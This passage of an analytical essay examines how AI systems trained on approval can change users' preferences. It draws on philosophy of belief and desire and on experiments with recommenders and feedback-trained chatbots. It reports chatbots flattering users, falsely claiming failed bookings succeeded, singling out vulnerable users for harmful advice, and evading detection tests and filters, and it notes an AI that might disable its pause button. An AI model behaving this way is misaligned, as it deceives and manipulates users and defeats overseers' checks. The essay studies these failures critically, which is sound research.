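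Their suggested solution is a system that compares two courses of events only when the same instructions apply at the same times in both. If the instructions differ, it ranks neither course above the other. Such a system would try to do whatever Alice asked, but would have no reliable tendency to influence what she asked for. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say it is still unclear how to build this at scale.

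They also point out that current chatbot training is closer to their proposal than its usual description suggests. Raters typically judge whether a chatbot's answers are helpful, harmless and truthful, not which answers they themselves would want as users. An assistant might still gain by changing what people regard as good assistance, but that is harder when the raters are not the people it talks to every day.

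When Alice asks for fast food, what the assistant should do depends on the role she gave it. A waiter should bring the burger, while a dietitian should at least mention her health. A good general assistant would probably remind her of her first instruction, ask what had changed, and order the food if she had a considered answer. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want the assistant to respect her autonomy, but they also say her values can take priority over her immediate requests. They don't say which should prevail here, so the people negotiating the standard would have to decide. The months of soothing would violate any plausible version of that standard.

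### Limits on how far preferences move

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, treat alignment as a problem of control, like steering a vehicle whose course matters as well as its destination. They think AI can't avoid shaping preferences, and expect ParetoUD, with its veto for every version of a person, to recommend inaction too often. Their system tries to increase a person's well-being, which it can only estimate, using policies that meet five conditions:

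- Her immediate wants, goals, identity and values do not come into too much conflict.
- At the end, she does not regret the course of events too much.
- The system does not move her preferences too far from where they would otherwise have been.
- Factual errors in the beliefs behind her preferences are not expected to grow.
- The less certain the system is about what she wants, the more it keeps her options open.

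The third condition is the most precise. Let θ(*t*) be her state of mind at step *t*, π the system's policy, *n* a baseline policy and *d* a measure of distance. Then

Δ(*t*) = *d*(average θ(*t*) under π, average θ(*t*) under *n*)

must stay below one limit at every step, and the sum of Δ(*t*) over all steps must stay below another.

Suppose Alice's wish to eat well would have stayed at 6 on a scale from 0 to 10. An assistant that lowers it to 3 has a Δ of 3 and breaks a step limit of 1. One that lowers it to 5 stays within the step limit but adds 1 to the total every day the change lasts, so a total limit of 30 allows the change to last a month. A permanent improvement of 1 point would reach the total limit just as quickly. Because the formula compares averages, an assistant equally likely to move her to 3 or to 9 has a Δ of zero. Comparing the probabilities of all the possible outcomes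 would fix that particular problem.

The baseline is a larger problem. Kanwal and Tran allow it to vary, so a designer might compare an AI tutor with a human tutor rather than with no tutor. They also admit that comparison with no intervention is inadequate when a person's life already involves something like addiction. Left to herself, Alice might have gone back to fast food within a week. Against that baseline, an assistant that helped her keep to her diet, as she asked, would use up its allowed influence.

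Their second condition creates an incentive to manufacture approval, since it depends on how Alice views the whole course of events at the end, and the soothed Alice has no regrets. Of the other conditions, the limit on influence might rule out what happened to her, and so might the condition on factual errors if the soothing made her underestimate the risk to her health. But relentless, accurate reassurance would satisfy the condition on errors.

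### Counting what a person could do

An AI could also ignore what people actually want. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, propose scoring an AI on people's power to achieve a wide range of possible goals. For each possible goal *g*, the AI estimates *V*(*g*), the probability that a person would achieve it if she had it, allowing for her mistakes and limited knowledge. Her power at that moment, in bits, is

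*W* = log₂ Σ *V*(*g*)^ζ

where the sum runs over all the goals and ζ is 2 in their experiment. Two goals that she can certainly achieve give her 1 bit of power. Four goals that she can each achieve with probability one half give 4 × ¼ = 1 inside the logarithm, and so 0 bits, because the formula favours reliable options.

This formula doesn't include her actual preferences. Stocking both fruits raises the score, but making her fond of bananas doesn't. Heitzig and Potham tested the idea in a small simulated grid where a locked door blocked a person. In all five training runs, the robot fetched the key, unlocked the door and moved out of the way, without knowing where the person wanted to go. The test shows that the objective can lead a robot to help in a very simple world with one person.

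Alice's diet is more complicated. Suppose she has two possible goals, eating well all year and abandoning the diet, and on her own she would manage the first with probability 0.3 and the second with certainty. The sum inside the logarithm is then 0.3² + 1² = 1.09. If the assistant offers to refuse all her later requests for fast food, and she may accept or decline, her chance of eating well rises to 0.9 and the sum to 1.81, so the assistant gains by making the offer. Once she has accepted, however, her chance of abandoning the diet might be only 0.1, and the sum falls to 0.82. At that point, releasing her from the arrangement would raise the sum again.

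An assistant that followed the score from moment to moment would therefore make Alice a promise and then break it. Heitzig and Potham give their AI an incentive to make binding commitments, which she needs if she is only tired. But a binding commitment would also make the assistant refuse her after her doctor had relaxed the diet.

The formula removes a reason to change what people want but doesn't forbid doing so. The assistant loses nothing by soothing Alice as long as she could still eat well if she wanted to. Heitzig and Potham also expect that their AI might give people false beliefs about how others will behave when those beliefs make people better at achieving goals. It might also disable its own pause button if it judged itself very helpful. Someone who cares about how preferences change would have to add a rule about honesty.

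### Learning to pass the test

To train or check a system, a developer has to measure whether its influence is acceptable, using things like records of consent, notices about the methods used, or questionnaires given after a delay. The system may then learn to satisfy the measurement.

Suppose an assistant gets a reward of 2 for honest help and 10 for soothing Alice, with a penalty of 50 whenever a test catches the soothing. If the test catches it with probability *c*, the average reward for soothing is 10 − 50*c*, which is more than 2 when *c* is below 0.16. Even a test that catches nine attempts in ten can still fail, because there are many ways to soothe someone and training needs to find only one that the test catches less than 16 per cent of the time.

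Raising the penalty to 500 lowers the threshold to 1.6 per cent, but the penalty also applies to honest help that the test flags by mistake. If the test flags more than 0.4 per cent of honest help, the average reward for that help is negative, and the assistant does best by staying silent.

Consent has its own weakness, because an assistant can raise the rate at which people agree. It might learn that Alice says yes more often at nine in the evening than at nine in the morning. Kanwal and Tran separate the actions an AI chooses from the design of the interaction, which people control. Treating the timing and wording of consent requests as part of the design would remove this opportunity, though the AI would still choose what to say before each request.

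Heitzig and Potham try to limit such problems by having their AI favour high-scoring actions without always taking the best one. At the setting they used, it is 32 times as likely to choose one action as another with twice the expected loss. This gives some protection against flaws in the measure, but the AI still strongly favours whatever the measure rewards.

Reducing the assistant's gain from soothing Alice may do more to prevent it than raising the penalty. If the assistant's score rises with her contentment, it has an incentive to find ways of soothing her that the test misses. If outside raters judge its conduct instead, and her contentment adds nothing to the score, soothing her raises the score only when the raters mistake it for good help.

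## The view that preferences and beliefs cannot be cleanly separated

The usual objection to a fit objective assumes that one can tell a person's preferences from her beliefs. An assistant may correct the woman's mistakes about fruit but should leave her taste alone, so it has to know which is which. Some philosophers doubt that anyone has properly distinguished the two, and some states of mind seem to be both. If they are right, a designer can't simply tell an AI to change the world and never the preferences, but that doesn't mean the AI may change whichever is easier to change.

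### Beliefs that stay and desires that go

Smith distinguishes beliefs from desires with a test: a belief tends to disappear when its owner perceives that it is false, while a desire tends to last when its owner perceives that it is unsatisfied. Sobel and Copp give counterexamples for both. Fred is sure it won't rain, and he stays sure as storm clouds approach, although he agrees that it looks like rain. Jim is sure that 2 + 2 = 4, and no appearance could shake him. Neither man has a belief under Smith's test. Sue supports the 49ers, an American football team, until they start losing and then wants another team to win, so her desire changes with the facts in the way the test expects of a belief.

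Defending the test by saying that Fred doesn't trust what he sees makes the test depend on trust, which Sobel and Copp regard as its main weakness. An experienced driver who sees what look like puddles on a hot, dry road still believes the road is dry. An appearance removes a belief only if the person takes it to be accurate, and taking it to be accurate is itself a belief. So the test either relies on appearances alone, which often leave beliefs in place, or explains belief in terms of belief.

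This is a serious problem for defining beliefs and desires by the standards that apply to them, but the case against fit objectives doesn't need such a definition. Sobel and Copp agree that beliefs and desires are subject to different standards, and deny only that those standards are what make something a belief or a desire. Someone can therefore accept everything they say and still think the assistant should have fetched the apple.

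Sue's case is a stronger objection to the rule against changing preferences. Sobel and Copp consider the suggestion that she really wants to be supporting whichever team wins. If so, she has something like a fit objective for herself, and she meets it by changing her preference. They reply that she still has to want a particular team to win, even if the desire disappears when the team falls behind. An assistant scored on her satisfied preferences could do well just by keeping her up to date with the results. Few people would call that manipulation, but an assistant forbidden ever to change what she wants would have to hide the results from her.

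### Taking the desire as given

Humberstone tried to state the difference in another way in his paper *Direction of Fit* (1992). As Frost (2012), in *Mental Capacities and Their Imperfect Exercises*, explains, Humberstone thinks that beliefs and desires each come with a background intention about how to treat them. With the slash read as "given that", the two intentions are:

- for a belief: Intend(not believing *p* / not *p*)
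- for a desire: Intend(*p* / wanting *p*)

A believer intends not to believe *p* given that *p* is false, and someone with a desire intends *p* to come about given that she wants it. Both treat the condition after "given that" as fixed.

Suppose an AI assistant intends to make the sentence "If she wants an apple, she has one" true. The sentence is false only if she wants an apple and lacks one, so the assistant can make it true by removing her wish. Now suppose the assistant instead intends that she have an apple, given that she wants one. If her wish disappears, this intention lapses, so the assistant achieves nothing by removing the wish. The system that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose is similar to this second case, with instructions in place of wishes.

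Humberstone's proposal has problems as a theory of desire. A smoker trying to quit may crave a cigarette without intending to have one. Frost reports that Humberstone saw this difficulty and conceded that "intend" was the wrong word, but didn't supply the right one. Another problem is that intentions have a world-to-mind direction of fit, so the theory relies on what it is meant to explain. *Changing direction on direction of fit* (2012) raises a problem for Humberstone similar to the standard one for Smith, and argues that direction of fit concerns what ought to be the case.

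The smoker is also a problem for a designer who wants to use the slash. An assistant that took every desire as given would keep bringing the smoker cigarettes, even though she has a higher-order preference not to want them, so someone still has to decide which desires go after the slash.

Frost thinks the idea of direction of fit is hopeless because the two directions are not symmetrical. Every false belief is defective, but if a man wants to commit murder out of curiosity, there is no sense in which the world ought to change to suit him. Frost argues that Anscombe was really contrasting mistakes in judgment with mistakes in performance. On that reading, if a woman sends an AI assistant to get an apple and it argues for bananas instead, it has made a mistake in performance, and we can criticise it without any theory of desire.

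### The dance of the honeybee

Some representations seem to have both directions of fit at once. Millikan (1995), in *Pushmi-Pullyu Representations*, names them after a two-headed animal in the Doctor Dolittle stories. A honeybee's dance represents where the nectar is and also directs the other bees in the hive to go there. A hen's food call likewise brings her chicks to a place, and it does its job properly only if there is food there.

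Millikan denies that such a signal is just a belief and a desire joined together. The call makes a chick run over without the chick first concluding that there is food nearby, remembering that it wants to eat and inferring that it should run. An animal needs some ability to reason before it can use separate beliefs and desires, because it has to combine them to decide what to do. Millikan therefore expects separate beliefs and desires to have evolved later than these signals.

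The dance can still go wrong in two ways. It is inaccurate if the bees arrive and find no nectar, and it fails to guide them if there is nectar but they stay in the hive. Having both directions of fit is therefore different from having none. A score that counted only agreement between dances and flowers would be the same whether the dance had been corrected or the flowers had been moved to match it.

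Millikan thinks human intentions are probably like this too. Suppose a woman intends to buy apples on Saturday. The same mental state may send her to the shop and let her plan around being there, for example by not arranging to meet a friend then. Storing the information twice would waste space in the brain. If this is right, an assistant that tells her the shop will be shut on Saturday can't correct her forecast without also ending her intention, because they are a single state, though she may still want apples.

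Millikan gives another example of how a true statement can steer someone. A parent who says "We don't eat peas with our fingers" is both describing what people do and telling the child what to do. Millikan suspects that adults grasp many social roles in this way. The assistant in the cold room might truthfully tell the occupant that most people in her street keep their homes at 18 degrees. The occupant might then start to want 18 degrees herself, although she has learned nothing about her own comfort.

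It is unclear how common representations that are both descriptive and directive are. In *Teleosemantics and Pushmi-Pullyu Representations*, Artiga objects that theories like Millikan's, which explain what a representation means by its biological function, would make every representation both. But if every representation were both, an assistant could not guarantee that any information it gave people would leave their motives unchanged.

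### One error and two ways to reduce it

A theory in neuroscience appears to make preferences and beliefs even harder to separate. *Whatever next?* (Clark, 2013) discusses the idea that brains are essentially prediction machines that use prediction for both perception and action. In the version called active inference, perceiving and acting both reduce prediction error, the mismatch between the brain's predictions and its sensory input. Someone who expects her cup to be on the left of the table and sees it on the right can remove the error by either revising her expectation or moving the cup.

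A robot reportedly shown at an artificial life conference illustrates the choice. Its designers gave it an expectation of how a handshake goes and a single parameter for how much it revises that expectation when it meets a real hand. At a low setting it hardly revises the expectation and its handshake is forceful, while at a high setting it gives way completely and its handshake is weak.

In a simplified version, suppose a person's hand is 10 centimetres from where the robot expects it, and let *k* be the share of this gap that the robot closes by revising its expectation. It closes the rest by pushing the hand:

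change in expectation = 10*k*, change in hand = 10(1 − *k*)

When *k* is 0.9, the expectation moves 9 centimetres and the hand moves 1. When *k* is 0.1, the hand moves 9. The person would certainly know how rough the robot was, but the final gap can't be used to measure this because it is zero in both cases.

Shea (2013), in *Perception versus action*, replies to Clark that perception and action differ in direction of fit even if they share a computation. In perception, the brain adjusts its expectations to match sensory input. In action, it holds a goal fixed and changes the world until sensory input matches the goal. Both involve the same kind of error, but the brain uses it differently in each.

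Shea's example is blood sugar. Suppose the body has a target of 5 units and the level is 3. Changing the target to 3 would cancel the error but leave the animal short of sugar. If the target is fixed, the animal has to eat. Shea uses this to answer a well-known puzzle about prediction theories, the question of why creatures don't just sit in a dark room where nothing surprising happens. Sitting there won't raise an animal's blood sugar to a target it can't revise. Zinke's example of Ben shows what can happen when the target can move. Ben is starving, and the preference adjustment machine makes him want to starve.

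Shea allows that goals and descriptions may be two ends of a continuum, with many states in the middle. Even then, he says, the prediction theory has to explain what puts a given state at one end rather than the other. A fit objective leaves the same question open.

A single setting of *k* for everything would make a poor assistant. The assistant should yield almost completely in its estimate of what the woman wants, and hardly at all on whether she has her apple. Closing the gap by changing her wishes is also much more like the robot pushing the hand than revising its expectation, because it changes something other than the assistant itself.

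### Wanting a medicine that does not work

Even where beliefs and desires are distinct, many preferences depend on beliefs. In *Preference Change*, Strohmaier and Messerli distinguish preferences that change because a person learns something about the world from those that change fundamentally.

Suppose a woman is ill and wants a medicine because she thinks it has a 60 per cent chance of curing her. If she values a cure at 100 and avoiding the side effects at 10, the medicine is worth 0.6 × 100 − 10 = 50 to her. She then learns that the chance is only 5 per cent. The medicine is now worth 0.05 × 100 − 10 = −5, so she no longer wants it, although she cares about her health and the side effects as much as before. An assistant that told her the truth would have changed what she wants, but keeping quiet would have been wrong.

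A fit objective doesn't reward the assistant for telling the truth, however. If it is scored only on whether her preference about the medicine is satisfied, each of these outcomes is a match:

| | The medicine works | The medicine doesn't work |
|---|---|---|
| **The assistant gets it for her** | She has what she wants and will probably recover | She has what she wants and stays ill |
| **The assistant convinces her it is useless** | She doesn't want it, because she has been deceived | She doesn't want it, because she knows the truth |

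If the medicine is hard to find, the assistant does best by calling it useless, whether or not that is true, but if it is on the shelf, handing it over may be easier than explaining the evidence. Unlike telling the woman that her banana is an apple, lying about the medicine changes what she wants, because it removes the belief her preference depends on.

A designer could score the assistant on her more basic preference for being well. Lying to her would then not raise its score, because she would still be ill. How much this protects her depends on whether preferences themselves can change, a dispute that Strohmaier and Messerli describe. Traditional decision theory assumes stable preferences, and some philosophers might say that only people's information changes. If so, an AI could alter what people want only by informing or misleading them, and a strict rule of honesty would prevent most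 of the harm.

Strohmaier and Messerli argue that fundamental preferences do sometimes change. They quote a line from Shakespeare's *Much Ado About Nothing* about a man who loves a meat in his youth and can't stand it in old age. He needn't have learned anything new about the meat. If an AI could cause changes like this, for instance by serving the woman bananas until she grew fond of them, a rule of honesty wouldn't prevent it from doing so.

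### Preferences that form when somebody asks

Sometimes a person has no earlier preference to protect. Strohmaier and Messerli doubt that someone choosing from a film streaming service has a preference between every two films on it. If she ranks them all, she gains new preferences, which they count as a kind of preference change. Some researchers, especially economists, take preferences as given and leave how people form them out of decision theory. Psychologists have studied this directly, and Strohmaier and Messerli cite an overview by Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic (2006).

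The view that an AI should hold preferences fixed has difficulty with preferences a person hasn't formed yet. Suppose an AI assistant is buying fruit for a woman who has never thought about whether she prefers quinces to figs. The preferences it is supposed to hold fixed don't settle which fruit to buy. The assistant can ask her, but the question may lead her to form a preference, and the way it asks may affect which one. Leaving the choice to the shop's display would influence her as well.

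People's preferences can also fail to form a consistent order. Strohmaier and Messerli cite empirical results, going back to Amos Tversky's 1969 work, which suggest that someone may prefer one thing to a second and the second to a third without preferring the first to the third. In an extreme case, the preferences form a circle. Suppose the woman prefers apples to bananas, bananas to pears and pears to apples. Her assistant asks her to choose between two of the fruits, and then between the one she picked and the third.

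| Her first choice is between | She picks | She then ends up with |
|---|---|---|
| **Apple and banana** | Apple | Pear |
| **Banana and pear** | Banana | Apple |
| **Pear and apple** | Pear | Banana |

An assistant that has only bananas can begin by asking her to choose between pears and apples. It tells her nothing false and changes none of her three preferences, but she ends up choosing bananas. A score based on her final choice would count this as a success. If the assistant picked the first pair at random, she would end up choosing each fruit a third of the time. The order would still affect her choice, but the assistant could no longer set it for its own convenience.

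The woman who came in wanting an apple and the smoker who wanted to stop both had preferences before anyone asked, so not all preferences are made up on the spot. An assistant can respect preferences like theirs and still need another rule for people who haven't made up their minds.

### How far a preference should give way

Suppose the occupant of the cold room wants it at 24 degrees partly because she thinks cooler rooms cause colds, and would want 18 if she knew that they don't. Her preference mixes belief and desire, and it may be impossible to say exactly where one ends and the other begins. An honest account of the evidence would still lower her preferred temperature to 18. An assistant that could never change her preferences would have to leave it at 24.

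The fit objective gets this wrong in a different way, because how far the assistant moves her preference depends on how hard she is to persuade, when it should depend on what she has got wrong. The assistant moved her preference by 10 degrees when persuasion was easy, but by only about 0.6 when it was hard, which would leave most of her mistake in place. The evidence about colds is the same in both cases.

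## Do trained systems change users to raise their scores?

If an AI optimizes over a long enough horizon, its highest-scoring policy may be to change what people want, but training may never find that policy. A system learns from what it happens to try, and it may not try persuasion often enough or connect a later gain with something it did weeks earlier.

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) distinguishes between incentives that are present, revealed and pursued. An incentive is present if some behaviour would raise the score. It is revealed if the learning method, given enough capacity and training, would pick up that behaviour more often than by chance. It is pursued if the system actually behaves that way. The arithmetic in the cold room example shows only that an incentive is present.

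A rising score doesn't show that a system is acting on this incentive. Suppose an assistant trained on users' ratings serves the woman who has a banana and wants an apple. It can raise its average rating in at least four ways without getting her an apple.

| Behaviour | What the assistant does | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| **Telling users what they want to hear** | It praises her excellent taste in fruit | Her mood |
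| **Misleading users about the outcome** | It tells her the banana in the bag is an apple | Her beliefs |
| **Selecting users who are easy to please** | It serves her so badly that she leaves, and keeps the customers who like bananas | Who uses it |
| **Changing what users want** | It teaches her to want bananas | Her preference |

The argument about fit objectives predicts the behaviour in the last row. The behaviours in the other rows may be just as harmful, but they are different faults that need different remedies.

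### Moving simulated users to where they are easy to serve

The clearest example of a trained system changing preferences comes from a simulated recommender system. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, represented each user's preference as a direction, like a needle on a dial marked in degrees. Each item also had a direction, and a user got more value from items that pointed the same way as her needle. She chose from a list with

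probability of choosing an item ∝ (its share of the list) × e^(*β* × its value to her)

where *β* measures how reliably she picks what she likes. The simulation made *β* depend on where her needle pointed. It had one peak of 1 at 80 degrees and another of 4 at 270 degrees, and all the users started near 130.

Suppose a user values half the items on a list at 1 and the other half at 0. She picks an item she likes 73 per cent of the time when *β* is 1 and 98 per cent of the time when *β* is 4. A recommender can therefore get more engagement from her by shifting her preferences to a point where she chooses more predictably, just as the assistant making tea and coffee did better with a more predictable drinker.

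Users' preferences changed according to a rule adapted from economics. Users drifted towards preferences they expected to be easy to satisfy, given what the recommender had been showing them, but also gave weight to what they already liked. They were rather like Elster's fox, who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour, and the recommender controlled which options were within their reach.

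Carroll and colleagues trained one recommender to look only at the next choice and another, by reinforcement learning, to look further ahead. Both pushed users towards one region of the dial, but the far-sighted recommender did so much more strongly. The table gives the total value of the items users chose, judged by three sets of preferences. "Undisturbed" preferences are those users would have developed if a recommender had shown them items at random.

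| | By preferences at the time | By first preferences | By undisturbed preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Short-sighted** | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| **Far-sighted** | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| **Far-sighted, with a penalty** | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The far-sighted recommender got the most engagement by giving users items that had slightly negative value according to their initial preferences. The same users stayed throughout, so it didn't gain by driving anyone away. In this simulation, at least, training led the recommender to raise engagement by changing users' preferences.

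The penalised recommender in the last row is trained on three equally weighted scores, which value its items by users' current preferences (real-time reward, the usual score), their initial preferences (initial reward), and the preferences they would have had without the recommender's influence (natural-shifts reward). The penalty kept users' preferences much closer to what they would otherwise have been, and the total of the three scores rose from 6.33 to 16.05. Because the recommender was trained to maximise that total, the rise is better evidence that the training worked than that the total measures what is good for users.

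Engagement fell from 7.49 to 5.28, about 30 per cent. Carroll and colleagues call this drop slight, but a company that depends on engagement would probably disagree.

A real company can't observe its users' preferences directly, so the researchers also tested whether they could estimate them. They trained a neural network on 7,500 simulated histories, each ten choices long, to predict a user's next choice. The network had to estimate the user's current preference first and derive the choice from it. To forecast the effect of a new recommender, they had the recommender show the network a list, drew a choice from the network's prediction, added that choice to the history and repeated the process. The estimates of preferences were nearly as accurate as a calculation that used the simulation's true rule.

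The network overestimated the worst recommender, the far-sighted one, valuing its items at 1.28 by users' initial preferences when the true figure was −0.08. The network still ranked the penalised recommender higher, and a penalised recommender trained entirely on choices simulated by the network did almost as well as one trained on the "real" users.

Carroll and colleagues chose a setting in which a far-sighted system would act on its incentive to change users, and they say that not every real setting will be like that. Their result shows that training can find a policy that does this when some preferences produce higher scores than others and users' preferences shift easily. It provides little evidence about how often either condition holds for real people.

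Recommender research still has the same difficulty telling good service from influence. *World Model-Guided Reinforcement Learning via Counterfactual User Engagement Simulation* (2026) uses a learned model of the user as a source of reward for training recommenders. When the researchers edit a user's history, the model's predicted interest in related items drops sharply, so its predictions do depend on that history. They then compare recommenders by their total reward over ten simulated turns, which would rise whether a recommender had followed users' tastes or changed them.

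### Losing the difficult users

Suppose a news site has 100 readers. It predicts clicks correctly 90 per cent of the time for 50 of them and half the time for the other 50, so its overall accuracy is 70 per cent. If 40 of the unpredictable readers stop using the site, its accuracy rises to 83 per cent, even though no reader's interests have changed and the site predicts no individual reader better than before.

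Krueger and colleagues built a simulated news site where readers' interests and their loyalty to the site could both change. Whenever the site showed a reader an article, readers of her type became more interested in its topic. Their loyalty rose or fell depending on how much they liked the top article. The recommender's task was to predict clicks.

One experiment compared ordinary training with population-based training, which trains many copies of a system side by side and periodically replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Each copy learns only to predict the next click, but this selection favours copies whose readers have become easy to predict. Over 20 trials, population-based training produced more accurate recommenders. It also made both the mix of readers and their interests change faster, and interests changed more overall. The readership typically narrowed to a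 single type within a few hundred steps.

Krueger and colleagues' recommenders both selected users and changed what users wanted. Unusually, the researchers measured the two changes separately, which is useful because the accuracy figure alone doesn't show how much each contributed. The simulation was built so that both changes would happen to some extent under any recommender. Population-based training made them larger than ordinary training did, but only in recommenders with an accuracy above 60 per cent. Below that, it caused less change than ordinary training, so a test on a weak system could be falsely reassuring.

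Another of their experiments counts against the idea of making an AI safe by having it look only one step ahead. In it, an agent repeatedly chooses whether to cooperate or defect, and its reward depends on its own previous choice.

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| **Defected last time** | −½ | −1 |
| **Cooperated last time** | ½ | 0 |

Defecting always earns half a point more immediately than cooperating, but an agent that always defects averages −½, while one that always cooperates averages 0. An agent that maximises only its present reward should therefore defect. Agents did so under simple training, but under population-based training they often learned to cooperate, although the reward was the same. Q-learning, a standard method, also led to cooperation 80 to 90 per cent of the time in three runs out of five, without any selection among copies. Cooperation is harmless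 here, but it represents any action that gives up present reward for later reward, which could include spending three weeks teaching a user to like bananas.

Krueger and colleagues tried to prevent this by rotating the agents among copies of the environment, so that each agent's investment benefited whichever agent came next. This nearly removed the effect in the simple tests but didn't work on the simulated news site.

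### Chatbots trained for a thumbs-up

Chatbots can say things to users, which gives them many more ways to earn a good rating. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small safety-tuned model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on feedback from users simulated by another language model, which rated each reply from 1 to 10. They treated the best sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the worst sixteenth as thumbs-down, updated the chatbot, and repeated the process. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds, and the same pattern appeared in three sizes of another model, Gemma-2.

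The experiments used four kinds of conversation. In the therapy conversations, users wanted approval for something harmful. One user was a pharmacist with a gambling problem who was thinking of taking medication from work to sell. She asked to be told it was all right, and the trained chatbot called the plan clever and told her to watch the inventory. In the political conversations, the chatbot learned to agree strongly with whatever the user seemed to believe. In both kinds of conversation, the chatbot mainly told people what they already wanted to hear.

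The advice conversations come closer to changing what someone wants. In these, users were undecided about things like trying cigarettes or online gambling. The chatbot learned to leave out the drawbacks, and many more users went ahead. The simulation was set up so that users who went ahead had a good experience and gave higher ratings, which Williams and colleagues call unrealistic. Leaving out the drawbacks also misleads people about the risks, so it is hard to say how much the chatbot changed their preferences and how much it changed their beliefs.

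The booking conversations are the most interesting for the argument about direction of fit. A user asks for a flight or a theatre ticket, and the booking tool fails where the user can't see it. Admitting the failure tends to get a poor rating. The chatbot learned to claim falsely that the booking had gone through, but it also learned to ask whether the user really wanted to go to New York in such weather. The chatbot can't book the trip, but its question may change what the user wants, and a user who no longer wants to go won't be disappointed by the failed booking.

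This is weak evidence that training can produce the predicted behaviour in a language model. The tool failed every time, so the chatbot could never book the trip instead of talking the simulated user out of it. In the example that Williams and colleagues print, the error message also included an instruction not to suggest buying tickets after an error, which may have made discouragement more likely. The conversation ended after two turns, and nobody asked the simulated user the next day whether he still wanted to go. The researchers call what they found "feedback gaming" and distinguish it from deeper and more lasting influence, such as changing someone's preferences or values.

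Williams and colleagues also trained over longer horizons of up to ten steps, where the incentive to change people should be stronger. The training was unstable, and harmful behaviour didn't increase significantly compared with one or two steps. The incentive may be weaker than expected, but they blame their training method, which seems the more likely explanation.

### Which users the chatbot misled

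Most people probably wouldn't reward a therapist for encouraging them to steal. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated the therapy experiment with a population in which only some users would. Even when these users made up just 2 per cent of the population, the chatbot learned to recognise them and give them harmful advice, while giving everyone else sensible replies.

At first, the chatbot had notes describing the vulnerable users as gullible or too dependent on it, but it could also learn to tell the two groups apart by a trait as arbitrary as liking red or blue. When the groups' opening messages were identical, it had to work out from the conversation which kind of user it was talking to, and it made more mistakes. In that case, 75 per cent of its conversations with vulnerable users were harmful, compared with 20 per cent of those with other users.

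The chatbot raised its score by treating people differently. This is easy to confuse with selecting users who are easy to please, but nobody left or joined. Because the chatbot treats people differently, its behaviour is hard to catch. If a chatbot harms 2 per cent of users and an inspector reads 50 conversations at random, there is a 36 per cent chance that none of them is harmful.

Adding safety examples to the training data, even until they made up three-quarters of it, did little to reduce the chatbot's harmful replies in the therapy conversations. But it did improve the chatbot's results on standard tests of toxicity and sycophancy (the tendency to flatter and agree with users), so a developer relying on those tests would have thought the problem was shrinking.

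The other safeguard used a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often helped, but in the booking conversations it stopped the chatbot from lying and led it to discourage people from booking instead. Once the safeguard blocked attempts to change users' beliefs, trying to change their wishes became the better way to earn high ratings. This happened even though the researchers had told the second model what deception in these conversations would look like.

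### What real people have rewarded

In April 2025, OpenAI released and quickly withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then a main model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the update flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Its training had included a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down. OpenAI thinks that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

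Before the release, some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the usual evaluations looked good and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. OpenAI's release checks did not include a test for sycophancy. The company finished rolling out the update on 25 April and began to withdraw it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people a week were using ChatGPT at the time.

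In this episode, OpenAI mostly describes a model telling users what they wanted to hear, though people often mention it alongside the fear that AI will reshape what users want. Some users may have come to want different things after a chatbot fed their anger, but OpenAI's account includes no measurements of that. It also gives no sign that training favoured flattery because of any later change in users. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone*, the company said it had relied too much on short-term feedback and too little on how people's preferences developed over time. To earn its reward by slowly changing people, a system would need a score that counted long-term results.

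The cause is also uncertain, since OpenAI changed several things at once. Causes are uncertain in sycophancy research more generally. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) calls the evidence that training on human feedback makes models more sycophantic "mostly observational". It is often unclear whether the sycophancy comes from the learned reward, the method that optimises it, or how they interact.

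A large experiment with real people gives a better idea of the effect's size. Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, fine-tuned a small Llama model on ratings people gave chatbots in 2023. Two years later, 530 of those people talked to the fine-tuned models and the original without knowing which was which. Fine-tuning raised sycophancy by 0.50 and relationship-seeking (behaving more like a friend than a tool) by 0.63, both on scales from 1 to 10. People rated conversations with more of either trait higher.

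These traits probably account for only part of the fine-tuned models' success. Each extra point of sycophancy went with 2.25 more points on a 100-point rating scale, so the increase of 0.50 corresponds to about 1.1 points. The same calculation gives 0.7 points for relationship-seeking and 2.2 for being more specific. The two fine-tuned models beat the original by 4.3 and 5.8 points. The trait estimates are based on correlations, so they give only a rough idea of why people preferred one model to another.

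The experiment's design rules out the predicted effect as an explanation. The models learned from a fixed set of old ratings, so nothing they did to anyone could improve their ratings later in training. They could only learn to please people as they had been in 2023. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) reports another case, in which a model learned writing preferences that the experimenters had chosen. When they reversed a preference, the model reversed its style. This was ordinary learning, since the model could not change the preferences.

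In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small models to write sales pitches, campaign messages and social media posts that simulated audiences would choose over a rival's. Misleading or otherwise harmful content increased in 18 of 20 comparisons, although the researchers had told the models to stay truthful. The increases were often small in absolute terms. Misrepresentation in one model's sales pitches rose from 2.28 to 2.60 per cent. Disinformation in social media posts rose from 1.66 to 4.79 per cent for the other model but fell for the first.

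El and Zou showed real people pairs of product descriptions, one written before training and one after, and they chose the trained model's in 520 of 925 cases. The gain in persuasiveness was therefore not limited to the simulated audience used in training. But each simulated person made only one choice and had a fixed character. The models could learn what would appeal to these people or fool them, but couldn't gain by making them more receptive to later descriptions. Williams and colleagues also cite a 2024 study by Wen and colleagues, in which training on human feedback led models to mislead people about whether their answers to factual and coding questions were correct.

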